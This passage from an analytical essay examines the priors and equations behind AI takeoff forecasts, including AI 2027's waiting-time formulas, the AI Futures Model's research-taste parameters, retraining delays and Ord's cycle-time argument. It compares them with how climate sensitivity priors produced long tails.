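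Every run of the simulation uses a speed-up of exactly 25, although the method that gave 26 had a 90% range of 8 to 139. Using 8, and lowering the later speed-ups in proportion, would stretch the ten-month path to about two years. Using 139 would shorten it to four months. Both changes are large, but the uncertainty about the waiting times is much larger.

### Why the upper tail passes 2100

Only the wait between coder and researcher has its own lognormal prior. For the two later gaps, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from a different wait, *w*, which is the number of years humans alone would need to get from AI as good as the company's median researcher to a superhuman researcher. They gave *w* a lognormal prior with a median of 5 years and an 80% range of 1 to 25.

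They also assumed that people would have done about ten years of AI research, measured at the 2025 level of effort, by the start of this wait. Equal gains in ability then take equal numbers of doublings of cumulative research. If *w* is 5, cumulative research grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. The gap from researcher to superintelligent researcher is twice as large by definition, so cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 human-only years.

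In general, let $G=1+w/10$ be the factor by which cumulative research grows during *w*. The wait from researcher to superintelligent researcher is

$$10\,G\,(G^2-1)$$

For the gap from there to superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how many jumps of the same size it would take. Their prior for this number, *j*, is lognormal with a median of 1.5 and an 80% range of 0.3 to 7.5. The wait is

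$$10\,G^3\,(G^{2j}-1)$$

With *j* at 1.5, this grows roughly as the sixth power of *G*, so modest differences in *w* become enormous:

| *w* | Researcher to superintelligent researcher | Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 human-only years (2 weeks) | 4.4 human-only years (3 days) |
| 5 years | 19 human-only years (3.5 months) | 80 human-only years (1.6 months) |
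| 25 years | 394 human-only years (6 years) | 18,000 human-only years (30 years) |

The published median for the final gap is 95 years instead of 80 because *w* and *j* both vary in the simulation. If *w* and *j* are both at their 90th percentiles, the final gap takes about 60 billion human-only years, and it still takes 100 million calendar years even if progress is hundreds or thousands of times faster. In about one run in six, the final gap alone lasts until after 2100.

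This is how the same priors produce a median takeoff of about a year and a 90th percentile beyond 2100. The formula contributes more to the tail than the lognormal shape does. In a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median equals the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile. For the final gap, the first ratio is more than 10,000 and the second is only 40. A lognormal prior with the same median and 10th percentile would have its 90th percentile at about 3,800 human-only years, or a little over six calendar years. The 90th percentile for superintelligence would then fall in the 2030s.

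Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that a million years was probably too high, though they could imagine software progress slowing dramatically if training compute never grew. That condition matters for reading the tail. Companies would build more chips during a wait of decades, so the dates beyond 2100 describe a world in which they don't. (The forecast also gives an upper end of 56 calendar years for the gap from researcher to superintelligent researcher. This is probably a slip for 5.6, since 380 human-only years work out to about six.)

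Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated the same gap without the formula. Their median was 11.5 human-only years, with a range of 1.75 to 27, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's range extended to 380. But the FutureSearch forecasters expected the gap to take one calendar year, compared with 0.3 years in the published simulation. They evidently thought people would need less time and AI would help much less.

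### The returns to research inside a waiting time

A prior on *w* is also a prior on *r*. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that going from AI as good as the median researcher to a superhuman researcher makes progress about five times as fast, which is 2.3 doublings of the pace. Dividing by the number of times cumulative research doubles gives

$$r=\frac{\log_2 5}{\log_2(1+w/10)}$$

This is the same quantity as in the Davidson and Houlden model, where the pace of progress also doubles *r* times for each doubling of cumulative research.

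| *w* | Implied *r* |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 17 |
| 5 years | 4.0 |
| 10 years | 2.3 |
| 25 years | 1.3 |
| 40 years | 1.0 |

The prior on *w* puts 95% of its probability below 40 years, so it gives a 95% chance that *r* is above 1 on the way to full automation, compared with 58% under Davidson and Houlden's prior. It also gives a more than 50% chance that *r* is above 3.6, the highest value that Davidson and Houlden allow. Their median *r* of 1.2 corresponds to a wait of 28 years, which is outside Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range. With *w* at 28 and *j* at 1.5, the formulas above give about 60 calendar years to superintelligence.

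The choice of variable doesn't explain the gap between 4 and 1.2. Each value of *w* corresponds to one value of *r*, so the median of one converts directly into the median of the other. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the 4 themselves and defended it. They argue that evidence on *r* from savings in compute leaves out abilities that older algorithms could never have reached. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson and Houlden double *r* to allow for such gains, but Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this too little.

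One advantage of a waiting time is that people can compare it with history, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did when they guessed that a scientific obstacle would take years but not decades. They pointed to game-playing AI, which went from AlphaGo to the far more data-efficient EfficientZero in less than a decade. A waiting time can also cover specific obstacles, such as a missing training environment, that have no obvious place in an equation for *r*.

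The drawback is that someone who answers "about five years" has also accepted an *r* of 4, probably without noticing. The implied *r* also depends on the estimate of past research, so the same five-year wait would imply an *r* of 7 if that estimate were 20 years instead of 10. There is also no historical comparison for 95 years of AI research on the same chips.

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, Lifland defended dividing the waits by a speed-up. He said the human-only years and the speed-up refer to the same stage of progress, so both already reflect how hard further improvements have become. But he also said the method's biggest weakness is that it is hard to know how to ask about human-only years.

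A prior on waiting times is probably better for a gap of a few years with obstacles that researchers can name. For longer gaps, a prior on *r* is better because at least some data bear on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland in effect made the same switch, since their formula for the later gaps models diminishing returns. Their organization, the AI Futures Project, has since replaced the forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which models the returns to research explicitly.

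### Criticism of the inputs

The forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* added up the forecast's median waits and got well over a century of human work, which the forecast expects to be done in about a year. The post called the forecast thorough and forthright, but said that because each guess in it depends on the one before, confidence in the result should be much lower than in any single guess.

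The post also doubted the speed-ups because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be accelerated limits how fast the whole job can go. If 1% of AI research stays at human speed, the total speed-up can't exceed 100 times, however fast the rest becomes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a superhuman researcher by definition does the whole job better than people and 30 times as fast, so no part of the work would stay at human speed. He did take compute for experiments seriously as a limit.

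This reply works only if the milestones are made harder to reach. If AI must master every awkward part of research before it counts as a superhuman researcher, the doubts about the speed-up become doubts about how long that milestone will take to reach. Greenblatt thought the speed-ups were too high and the human-only waits somewhat too long. These errors partly cancel, and overall he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than forecast, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

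The best-known critique of AI 2027's modeling is by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It covers the forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive, so it doesn't address the gap priors directly. titotal mainly objected that the equations had little empirical support and that their form largely determined the forecast. One curve, for example, reached infinite ability on a date that didn't depend on AI's starting ability. A similar objection applies to takeoff, where the formula for diminishing returns creates most of the upper tail.

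Other forum critics objected to the inputs themselves. One said they were intuitions nobody else could reproduce. Another argued that no feedback has ever trained anyone's intuitions about superintelligence, so even a stated median is more precise than the evidence allows.

Lifland answered that a forecast can't include all the important factors without some intuitive estimates, and that publishing them in a model lets other people see and change them. He also denied that the takeoff model assumes an explosion, citing its 90th percentile, which falls after 2100, and said that critics could enter their own estimates and get a probability below 50%. On AXRP, he accepted some of titotal's specific points but rejected the case against this kind of exercise. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the takeoff forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment."

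Lifland is right about transparency. Because he and Kokotajlo published their formulas, anyone can work out that a five-year wait implies an *r* of 4. But being able to change an input doesn't help a reader choose between a wait of 5 years and one of 28, and neither the forecast nor its critics offer evidence that could settle the choice.

### What the scenario's pace can test

AI 2027 made dated predictions about benchmark scores, company revenue, compute and other measures, which can be compared with actual progress. A measure that advances half as fast as predicted has a pace of 50%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65% in February. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

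These grades don't yet test the gap priors, because they cover the run-up to a superhuman coder and the priors describe what happens afterwards. The February grading stretched the scenario's one-year takeoff to about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029, but only by assuming that takeoff would lag in the same proportion as everything else.

The pace does provide some indirect evidence. Lifland expects a slow takeoff if the superhuman coder arrives late, because both would be signs that each gain in ability takes a lot of compute and research. But a pace of 70% to 90% should hardly change a forecast whose 80% range runs from three months to more than 70 years.

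In November 2026, the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. METR's estimate is evidence about the speed-ups, but it is little evidence of how long people would need without AI.

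If a superhuman coder and then a superhuman researcher arrive, forecasters will see the gap between them only in calendar time. A gap of 4.8 months fits four human-only years with speed-ups of 5 to 25 and eight human-only years with speed-ups of 10 to 50 equally well. Telling these apart would require measuring how fast the same researchers work without AI. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, said METR could no longer really measure this because nobody wants to give up using AI.

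## The AI Futures Model and a separate prior for each forecaster

The AI Futures Project published the successor to its AI 2027 takeoff forecast in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. The new model calculates the length of takeoff by simulating how an AI company turns chips and labor into better software, and no longer uses human-only waiting times. Lifland and Kokotajlo each chose their own priors. Brendan Halstead, who helped build the model, added a third set in 2026.

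### Research taste and runaway progress

The model divides AI research into two skills, coding and research taste. Coding is building experiments and getting them to run. Research taste is the ability to choose research directions, pick good experiments and learn from the results. Takeoff begins with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. It continues through full automation of AI research, when AI also has the research taste of the best human researcher, and ends with superintelligence.

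Better coding helps only up to a point, because experiments also need chips. Leaving out some exponents for diminishing returns, the model combines coding labor *L* and experiment compute *C* like this:

$$X=\big(wC^{\rho}+(1-w)L^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho<0$$

As *L* grows without limit, $L^\rho$ shrinks to zero and *X* levels off at $w^{1/\rho}C$, so even infinitely many coders could speed up experiments only by a limited factor. Taste multiplies *X*, so the fastest takeoffs in the model usually depend on taste.

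Suppose that the supply of chips and the amount of coding labor stay fixed. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. The growth rate of software *S* is then

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}\propto S^{\,m-\beta}$$

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the Davidson and Houlden model. If *m* is above β, better taste is enough to make progress accelerate. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. The ratio *m*/β corresponds to *r*, the returns to software research, with 1 as the threshold in both cases.

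The forecasters track how long it takes for AI's speed-up of research to double. Each doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before, where

$$b=2^{\,\beta/m-1}$$

Lifland's median parameters give an *m* of 0.248 and a β of 0.315. That makes *b* about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and progress does not run away. But his priors are wide. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, taste alone drives runaway progress in 38% of his runs, and *b* is below 0.7 in 17% of all his runs, making those runs at least as aggressive as the AI 2027 forecast.

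These two percentages give a rough estimate of the combined prior's width. A *b* of 0.7 corresponds to an *m*/β of about 2.1. If *m*/β follows a lognormal distribution with 38% of its probability above 1 and 17% above 2.1, its median is 0.71 and its 80% range runs from 0.17 to 3.0. On a logarithmic scale, this spread is almost twice that of Davidson and Houlden's prior on *r*. With their spread and the same median, the chance of runaway progress would fall from 38% to 29%, but the chance of the most extreme runs, those with *b* below 0.7, would fall by more than two-thirds, from 17% to 5%.

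### What the priors cover

The forecasters say openly that only some of their parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Several of the parameters that matter for takeoff are unanchored:

| Parameter | Lifland's estimate | What the data leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Taste slope (how much research skill AI gains from a given increase in effective compute) | Median 2.1, later 2.3 | Whether AI keeps improving at this rate beyond the best people |
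| Taste of the top researcher in a thousand, relative to the median researcher | Median 3.7, later 4 | Whether further gains in skill are worth as much |
| β | Median 0.315 | Whether ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate |
| Research speed with unlimited coding labor | 90% range of 2 to 201 times | How research would go if coding were free |

To estimate the taste slope, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. They treat human taste as lognormal. The top researcher in a thousand is 3.1 standard deviations above the median. If that person's taste is 3.7 times the median, each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The model applies the same factor to AI, so an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 45 times as valuable as that researcher's.

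A survey of 12 people gave some support to the constant factor within the human range. But no human is nine standard deviations above the median, and a reader who went through the model with its builders said he had no idea whether such a researcher could find ideas 50 times better. The model also has limits on taste, which slow the growth somewhat but need estimates too.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* provides a rough cross-check. Its guess is that ten times the effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of skill, with "huge error bars." The same increase also allows three times as many copies, each slightly faster. If each standard deviation is worth a factor of 1.5, *m* is about 0.22, close to Lifland's 0.248. This agreement is weak evidence because both numbers are guesses, and especially because they come from people who read each other's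 work.

A more basic objection is that *m* may not be constant. Another reader argued that taste is a set of rules of thumb rather than a general ability, and that researchers learn these rules from experiments and the rules go out of date as the field moves on. If so, taste can improve only as fast as the company can run informative experiments, which are limited by a fixed supply of chips. Reading every textbook would give AI a good start but wouldn't keep its taste current. On this view, *m* would fall during takeoff, and we could infer little from a prior on its starting value about whether a runaway could last.

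### Correlations, chosen and unchosen

The forecasters deliberately correlated how quickly AI improves at coding with how quickly it improves at taste. Some parameters also raise the effect of automation both before and after AI masters coding. Together these links make early takeoffs faster. Among the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a *b* below the AI 2027 value, about twice the share among all runs.

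Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. If takeoff starts late, companies will have built up vast amounts of compute. The first methods that work may also be inefficient, which would leave easy improvements to find. Both would make late takeoffs faster, so the correlation could have the opposite sign. Nobody has seen a takeoff, so the choice depends on which of these arguments seems stronger.

The structure of the model creates another correlation. The December version predicted the date of the automated coder by extrapolating time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete. One parameter determined whether each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that this parameter alone could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

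It also affected takeoff, although the model doesn't use time horizons after that point. A reader found that moving it from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four. To find out why, a member of the team changed a different parameter to delay the automated coder to about the same date, and takeoff took almost exactly as long. Takeoff is probably slower when it starts later because the supply of chips grows more slowly in later years.

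In August 2026 the forecasters gave most weight to a different method of predicting when the automated coder will arrive, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. In a simple version, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the speed-up is 2 now, that an automated coder requires 20, and that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. People can measure a coding speed-up at least roughly, and the required speed-up is easier to judge than the time horizon at which an AI could replace a coding staff. The change therefore made the forecast depend less on a parameter that data could hardly constrain. No similar substitute exists for the taste slope beyond human level.

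### Three forecasters

After the August revision, Lifland's median taste slope was 2.3, Halstead's was 2.69 and Kokotajlo's was 3. The next table estimates what these differences imply. It assumes that Lifland's *m* of 0.248 came from his earlier slope of 2.1, and it uses his December values for β and for the spread of *m*/β for all three forecasters. The forecasters chose their other parameters separately, so their own runs would give somewhat different numbers.

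| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher relative to median | *m*/β at these values | Rough chance that *m* exceeds β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.79 | 38% |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.91 | 43% |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 1.13 | 51% |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 1.19 | 53% |

With the top researcher at 4 times the median, the threshold is a slope of about 2.5. Lifland's best guess is just below it and Kokotajlo's is above it, so a run at Lifland's medians slows down without more chips, while a run at Kokotajlo's accelerates. Comparing only these runs would make the disagreement look much bigger than it is, because the two forecasters' chances of a runaway differ by only ten percentage points. The difference is small because each prior is so wide that much of its probability lies on the other side of the threshold from its median.

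The forecasters' final estimates for takeoff are even closer together. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. But Lifland's simulation had a median of about five years, so he corrected its output by about three years, far more than the half-year difference between his estimate and Kokotajlo's.

### Correcting results they did not believe

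Lifland changed the probabilities from his simulation as follows:

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Simulation | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| One to three years | 17% | 30% |
| More than three years | 57% | 40% |

His main reason was that the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These effects take longer to matter than better software, so most of the probability he moved went to takeoffs of one to three years. He also thought companies with abundant AI labor could switch to research that needs less compute. He thought unknown mistakes in the model were a reason to expect a slower takeoff, but a less important one.

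In 2026, Halstead corrected individual runs when forecasting the time from automated coder to AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To allow for faster chip production, he drew a maximum length for each run at random, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no maximum, and shortened any run that exceeded it. To allow for unknown steps that AI can't speed up, he also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum.

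These rules reduce the chance of a takeoff shorter than six months by a quarter. They also reduce the chance of one longer than three years by a quarter, longer than five years by half, and longer than ten years by three-quarters. Halstead thought that modeling AI's effect on chip production would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely, but if the simulation gave them a 40% chance, his caps would still leave 20%.

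He then reweighted the runs to match his own forecast of when the automated coder would arrive, which was less confident than the model's. Runs counted for less if the model gave their dates more probability than he did, and the others counted for more. Since early dates tend to come with fast takeoffs in the model, this also changed the takeoff forecast. Reweighting has an advantage over editing the two forecasts separately, because it keeps the relation the model implies between them.

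### Do the corrections amount to prior predictive checking?

Statisticians have a standard way of testing priors before data arrive, called prior predictive checking. They draw parameters from the priors, simulate the observations those parameters would produce, and see whether the results are plausible. For parameters θ and an observable result *y*, the simulated results follow the distribution

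$$p(y)=\int p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

A model of adult height might have one prior on the average and another on the spread. Each prior may look reasonable on its own, but if a tenth of the simulated adults are over three meters tall, at least one of the priors is too wide, and the statistician narrows it. The method is especially useful when it is hard to foresee how the parameters will combine, as in a takeoff model.

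Lifland and Halstead simulated from their priors and compared the results with what they believed, but then changed the results instead of the priors. The parameter distributions therefore no longer produce the published forecast, and anyone who uses the original runs to answer another question will get an uncorrected answer.

They had a good reason to leave the priors alone, since their complaint was mostly that the model lacked a mechanism. Raising the taste slope to make up for missing chip production would have given a more believable takeoff length for the wrong reason and made the fastest runs even faster. Halstead's caps are better understood as a crude extra component of the model. The maximum length is a new unanchored parameter, with the four equally likely values as its prior.

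The larger problem is that nobody has independent knowledge of the answer. Someone modeling adult height can check the model against known heights, but a forecaster checking a takeoff model has only the intuitions that the model was meant to improve. Adjusting the priors until the output felt right would reproduce those intuitions with more apparent precision. In August 2026, the forecasters tried to avoid this by choosing their parameters without looking at the results, except that Lifland looked at a simplified model first. Kokotajlo also deferred, at least partly, to the December model over his intuition that full automation of coding was closer.

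Checking a model against the present avoids this problem. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model threw out runs in which AI could already have automated more of the economy than it had. The AI Futures Model similarly has to match today's coding speed-up. Such checks can rule out impossible combinations of parameters, but many combinations that fit the present still produce different takeoff forecasts.

### When new software needs a new training run

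Until 2026 the model applied software improvements immediately, but a company that finds a better training method has to train a new AI before it gets the full benefit. The August revision simulated the leading company's training run explicitly, and very fast takeoffs became less likely. Halstead cited this previously omitted delay as an example of the unknown delays that led him to set a six-month minimum.

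Davidson and Houlden included retraining in a variant of their 2025 simulation, and the results hardly changed. An earlier research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), helps explain why. Suppose software has to double *N* times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company also has to halve its training time. This takes one more doubling of training efficiency, which lets the company train an equally capable AI in half the time, so *N* becomes *N* + 1.

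The note's median estimate for *N* was 5, so retraining raised it to 6 and the acceleration took about 20% longer. In the Davidson and Houlden model,

$$N=\frac{1}{p(1-1/r)}$$

With their median values for *p* and *r*, *N* is 20, and retraining makes almost no difference because it only raises the number of software improvements needed to 21. *N* is still 4.6 when *r* is at its maximum of 3.6 and *p* is at its median. Retraining would matter much more if *N* were 1, because it would double the number of improvements needed, but their priors never produce a run that extreme.

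This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter as AI progress speeds up. Forethought also modeled a sudden start, in which full automation arrives while training still takes months. The table gives the time until the equations produce unlimited progress:

| *N* | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
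| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Much of this slowdown comes from splitting compute rather than from waiting. The versions with retraining use half of the compute for training and half for research, which by itself roughly doubles every duration. With a 30-day first run, this split explains nearly the whole slowdown. With a 100-day first run, waiting adds roughly another half.

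The two groups' results differ partly because they asked different questions. Davidson and Houlden counted the progress in the fastest year of each simulation, which may come after training has become much shorter. The AI Futures forecasters measure the time from the automated coder onward, so a slow first training run counts in full. The AI Futures forecasters' priors also put more probability on very rapid acceleration, where retraining slows takeoff the most. A three-month training run adds a lot to a takeoff that would otherwise last four months, but little to one that would last five years.

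Developers can improve an existing AI without retraining it, by making it cheaper to run, writing better prompts or giving it better tools. If these gains were large enough, a takeoff of a few months would remain possible.

### Ord's argument about the time per cycle

Toby Ord (2026) takes up delays further in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, arguing that the usual equations make growth toward infinity look easier than it is because they treat improvement as continuous.

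Most takeoff models make the pace of progress a power of the current level *A*. If the power is above 1, *A* goes to infinity in a finite time, like the shrinking series of doublings in the Davidson and Houlden model. For a general rule $dA/dt=f(A)$, the time needed is

$$t^*=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

This is finite for $f(A)=A^{1.1}$ but infinite for $f(A)=A\ln A$, even though growth in the second case still speeds up forever and eventually overtakes every exponential. The power-law equation can't represent this intermediate case, so anyone who uses it assumes that all faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity in finite time.

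Ord considers the second case only a narrow possibility while progress is continuous. It becomes the normal one once progress comes in cycles. Let $T_n$ be the time for the *n*th trip around the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time. Each trip adds a finite amount to *A*, so *A* can go to infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many trips fit in before that date. That requires

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}T_n<\infty$$

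The sum of the cycle times $T_n$ is finite if each cycle takes half as long as the last, but infinite if $T_n$ shrinks as $1/n$, even though the cycles still become arbitrarily short. If there is any minimum cycle time, growth to infinity in finite time is impossible, however much each cycle achieves. When the sum is finite, adding the same small amount in every cycle is enough for such growth.

Ord thinks the cycles of AI improvement very likely have a minimum length. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but that affects only a small part of AI research. Better methods for large training runs take months to apply, and new chip-making machines can take decades. He thinks progress might accelerate while AI shortens the cycles, then settle into steady exponential growth at a much faster rate, and finally level off near some limit.

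This doesn't rule out an extreme takeoff, since no takeoff modeler needs software to become infinitely good. How much progress fits into a year depends on the length of each cycle and the gain in each. With Davidson and Houlden's conversion of eight software doublings to one year of progress, steady cycles give these results:

| Time per cycle | Software doubles each cycle | Improves tenfold | Improves a hundredfold |
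|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.5 years of progress in a year | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| One month | 1.5 | 5 | 10 |
| One week | 6.5 | 22 | 43 |

Monthly cycles can produce ten years of progress in one year only if each new AI benefits from a hundredfold gain in software. If software only doubles in each cycle, the cycles can last at most four and a half days. A takeoff modeler could put priors on the cycle length and the software gain per cycle. These quantities have an advantage over *m* and β because AI companies already know how long their training runs take. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times.

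### How much comes from the equation?

In the December version of the AI Futures Model, the prior determined how often a taste-only runaway happened, and the equation determined what happened next. Narrowing the spread of *m*/β to that of Davidson and Houlden's prior on *r* would cut the share of the most aggressive runs from 17% to 5%. Adding training time made very fast takeoffs less likely mainly by changing the equation. Responsibility for very fast takeoffs can't be divided uniquely between the prior and the equation, because the effect of changing either one depends on the other. For example, a high taste slope speeds up takeoff much less if every improvement has to wait for a training run.

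The equation can also limit the effect of a prior. In this model, *b* can't fall below 0.5, however high *m* is. If the speed-up first doubles in six months, it can't reach infinity in less than a year, and moving more probability to higher values of *m* won't change that. The forecasters acknowledge this limit as a shortcoming, though it still allows very fast takeoffs.

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about parameter values. The training-time revision supports him. Ord's argument does too, because measurements can't easily settle which equation is right. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite time could fit those numbers, but so could one that roughly follows $e^{0.05t^2}$, which is finite at every time. Choosing between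 them depends on how the relation continues far beyond the data.

A forecaster can deal with this by assigning probabilities to the equations too. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a minimum cycle time prevents the most aggressive runs should halve their probability, from 17% to about 8%. That 50% would also be a judgment, but a visible one, whereas using a single equation implicitly gives the alternatives no probability.

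### What the evidence from 2026 can anchor

P-Zero Research, a new evaluation organization, tested AI's research taste on tasks with checkable answers. In its preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 performed as well as expert humans. P-Zero had not yet published the evaluation when the forecasters used it in August 2026. Lifland raised his median taste slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his estimate of the top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4 times the median. The results also influenced Halstead's estimates. Kokotajlo's slope was already higher than theirs, so he left it at 3.

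This is the most direct evidence so far on the parameter that matters most for takeoff in the model. It shows that AI has reached expert level on some tasks sooner than Lifland expected, but it can't show whether taste keeps improving at the same rate above that level. Choosing an experiment whose value a tester can check may also be easier than setting a research direction whose value takes years to become clear. A modest increase in the slope, like Lifland's, seems reasonable.

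METR's November assessment of Anthropic bears on a different part of the model. If progress was twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In December 2025, Lifland's median parameters had implied a factor of only 1.1. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first describes only Anthropic, but they suggest that automation was having a larger effect than he had assumed.

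A total speed-up of 1.7 could come from fast coding with ordinary taste or from slower coding with better choices of experiment. The difference matters for takeoff because limited compute eventually stops further gains from coding. The assessment therefore anchors the starting point of the model better than it anchors *m* or β. Repeated measurements would help more. If AI kept increasing research effort but software progress didn't keep up, that would be evidence of a high β.

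### A six-week delay

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller-scale research. In December, the AI Futures Project used its model to estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the minimum delay. The project could study such policies because its August revision had added an explicit training run to the model.

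The estimate is plausible if research carries on during the pause, because the company can then start training in January with better methods than it had in November and recover most of the lost time. But how much it recovers depends on the same quantities that determine takeoff speed. If researchers can make most of their discoveries with small experiments and existing AI systems, they lose almost no time. If each round of progress needs a newly trained AI, as in Ord's cycles, they could lose most of the six weeks. A median over one set of priors doesn't show how the estimate changes between those two cases, which readers need to know to judge whether such pauses are worthwhile.

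## Climate sensitivity, where the same data met different priors

Climate scientists have struggled for much longer with a similar unknown, climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. An American panel put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C in 1979, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, gave the same range in 2013. Between those years, researchers published upper bounds from about 4°C to more than 14°C, sometimes using the same measurements.

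### A feedback loop with a long tail

Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, and melting snow and ice expose darker ground and water that absorb more sunlight. If every degree of warming leads to another *f* degrees, the total is

$$1.2\,(1+f+f^2+\dots)=\frac{1.2}{1-f}$$

*Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) used this equation to explain why estimates of climate sensitivity have long upper tails. The feedbacks from separate processes add up to *f*, but their effects on temperature reinforce each other. In one set of climate models, water vapor and related changes contribute 0.42 to *f*, clouds 0.17, and snow and ice 0.11. Separately, these would add about 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1°C, but together they add 2.8°C.

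Roe and Baker's main example gives *f* a bell curve with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which is typical of climate models. Equal steps in *f* then produce very unequal steps in warming:

| Position on the bell curve | *f* | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 0.39 | 2.0°C |
| One below | 0.52 | 2.5°C |
| Mean | 0.65 | 3.4°C |
| One above | 0.78 | 5.5°C |
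| Two above | 0.91 | 13.3°C |

Under this bell curve, warming has a 12% chance of exceeding 6°C and a 4% chance of exceeding 10°C. If *g* is the density of *f*, the density of the warming *T* is

$$h(T)=\frac{1.2}{T^2}\;g\!\left(1-\frac{1.2}{T}\right)$$

At high *T*, *g* approaches its value at *f* = 1, so the density falls only as 1/*T*². The bell curve also puts 0.4% of its probability on values of *f* above 1, which would mean runaway warming. Roe and Baker call such values unphysical.

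Roe and Baker concluded that better measurements of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range for climate sensitivity. Hannart and colleagues (2009) replied that within the same framework, a smaller spread in the feedback factor *f* reduces the uncertainty about warming almost in proportion. The arithmetic mostly supports this reply. Halving the standard deviation of *f* to 0.065 shrinks the 90% range from 2.1–8.8°C to 2.6–4.9°C. Roe and Baker are right about one band of temperatures, because the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8°C stays near 20% whether the standard deviation is 0.10, 0.13 or 0.20. But the chance of more than 8°C falls from 16% to 2% when the standard deviation drops from 0.20 to 0.10.

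The time to unlimited progress in the Davidson and Houlden model is also the sum of a geometric series. At their median values for *p* and the initial speed-up, it is close to

$$\frac{1.8\text{ months}}{1-1/r}$$

when *r* is not far above 1. So 1/*r* plays the part of *f*, and the time grows without limit as *r* approaches 1 from above. Near the threshold, a small error in *r* has a very large effect on the forecast, just as a small error in *f* does when *f* is high.

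However, the long tail in the climate equation consists of extreme warming, while in the takeoff equation it consists of slow explosions. Under Davidson and Houlden's prior on *r*, if *r* is above 1, the time to unlimited progress has a 7% chance of exceeding 20 months but can't be shorter than 2.7 months. Extreme speeds in their model depend more on the distance to limits, so Roe and Baker's mechanism can't justify a long tail of very fast takeoffs.

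### One set of measurements, two upper bounds

Researchers in the 2000s estimated climate sensitivity from the warming and satellite measurements of recent decades. Bayesian estimates also needed a prior, and many researchers chose a uniform one because it seemed neutral. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) lists studies that reached very different 5–95% ranges after a change of prior:

| Study | Prior | Range for climate sensitivity |
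|---|---|---|
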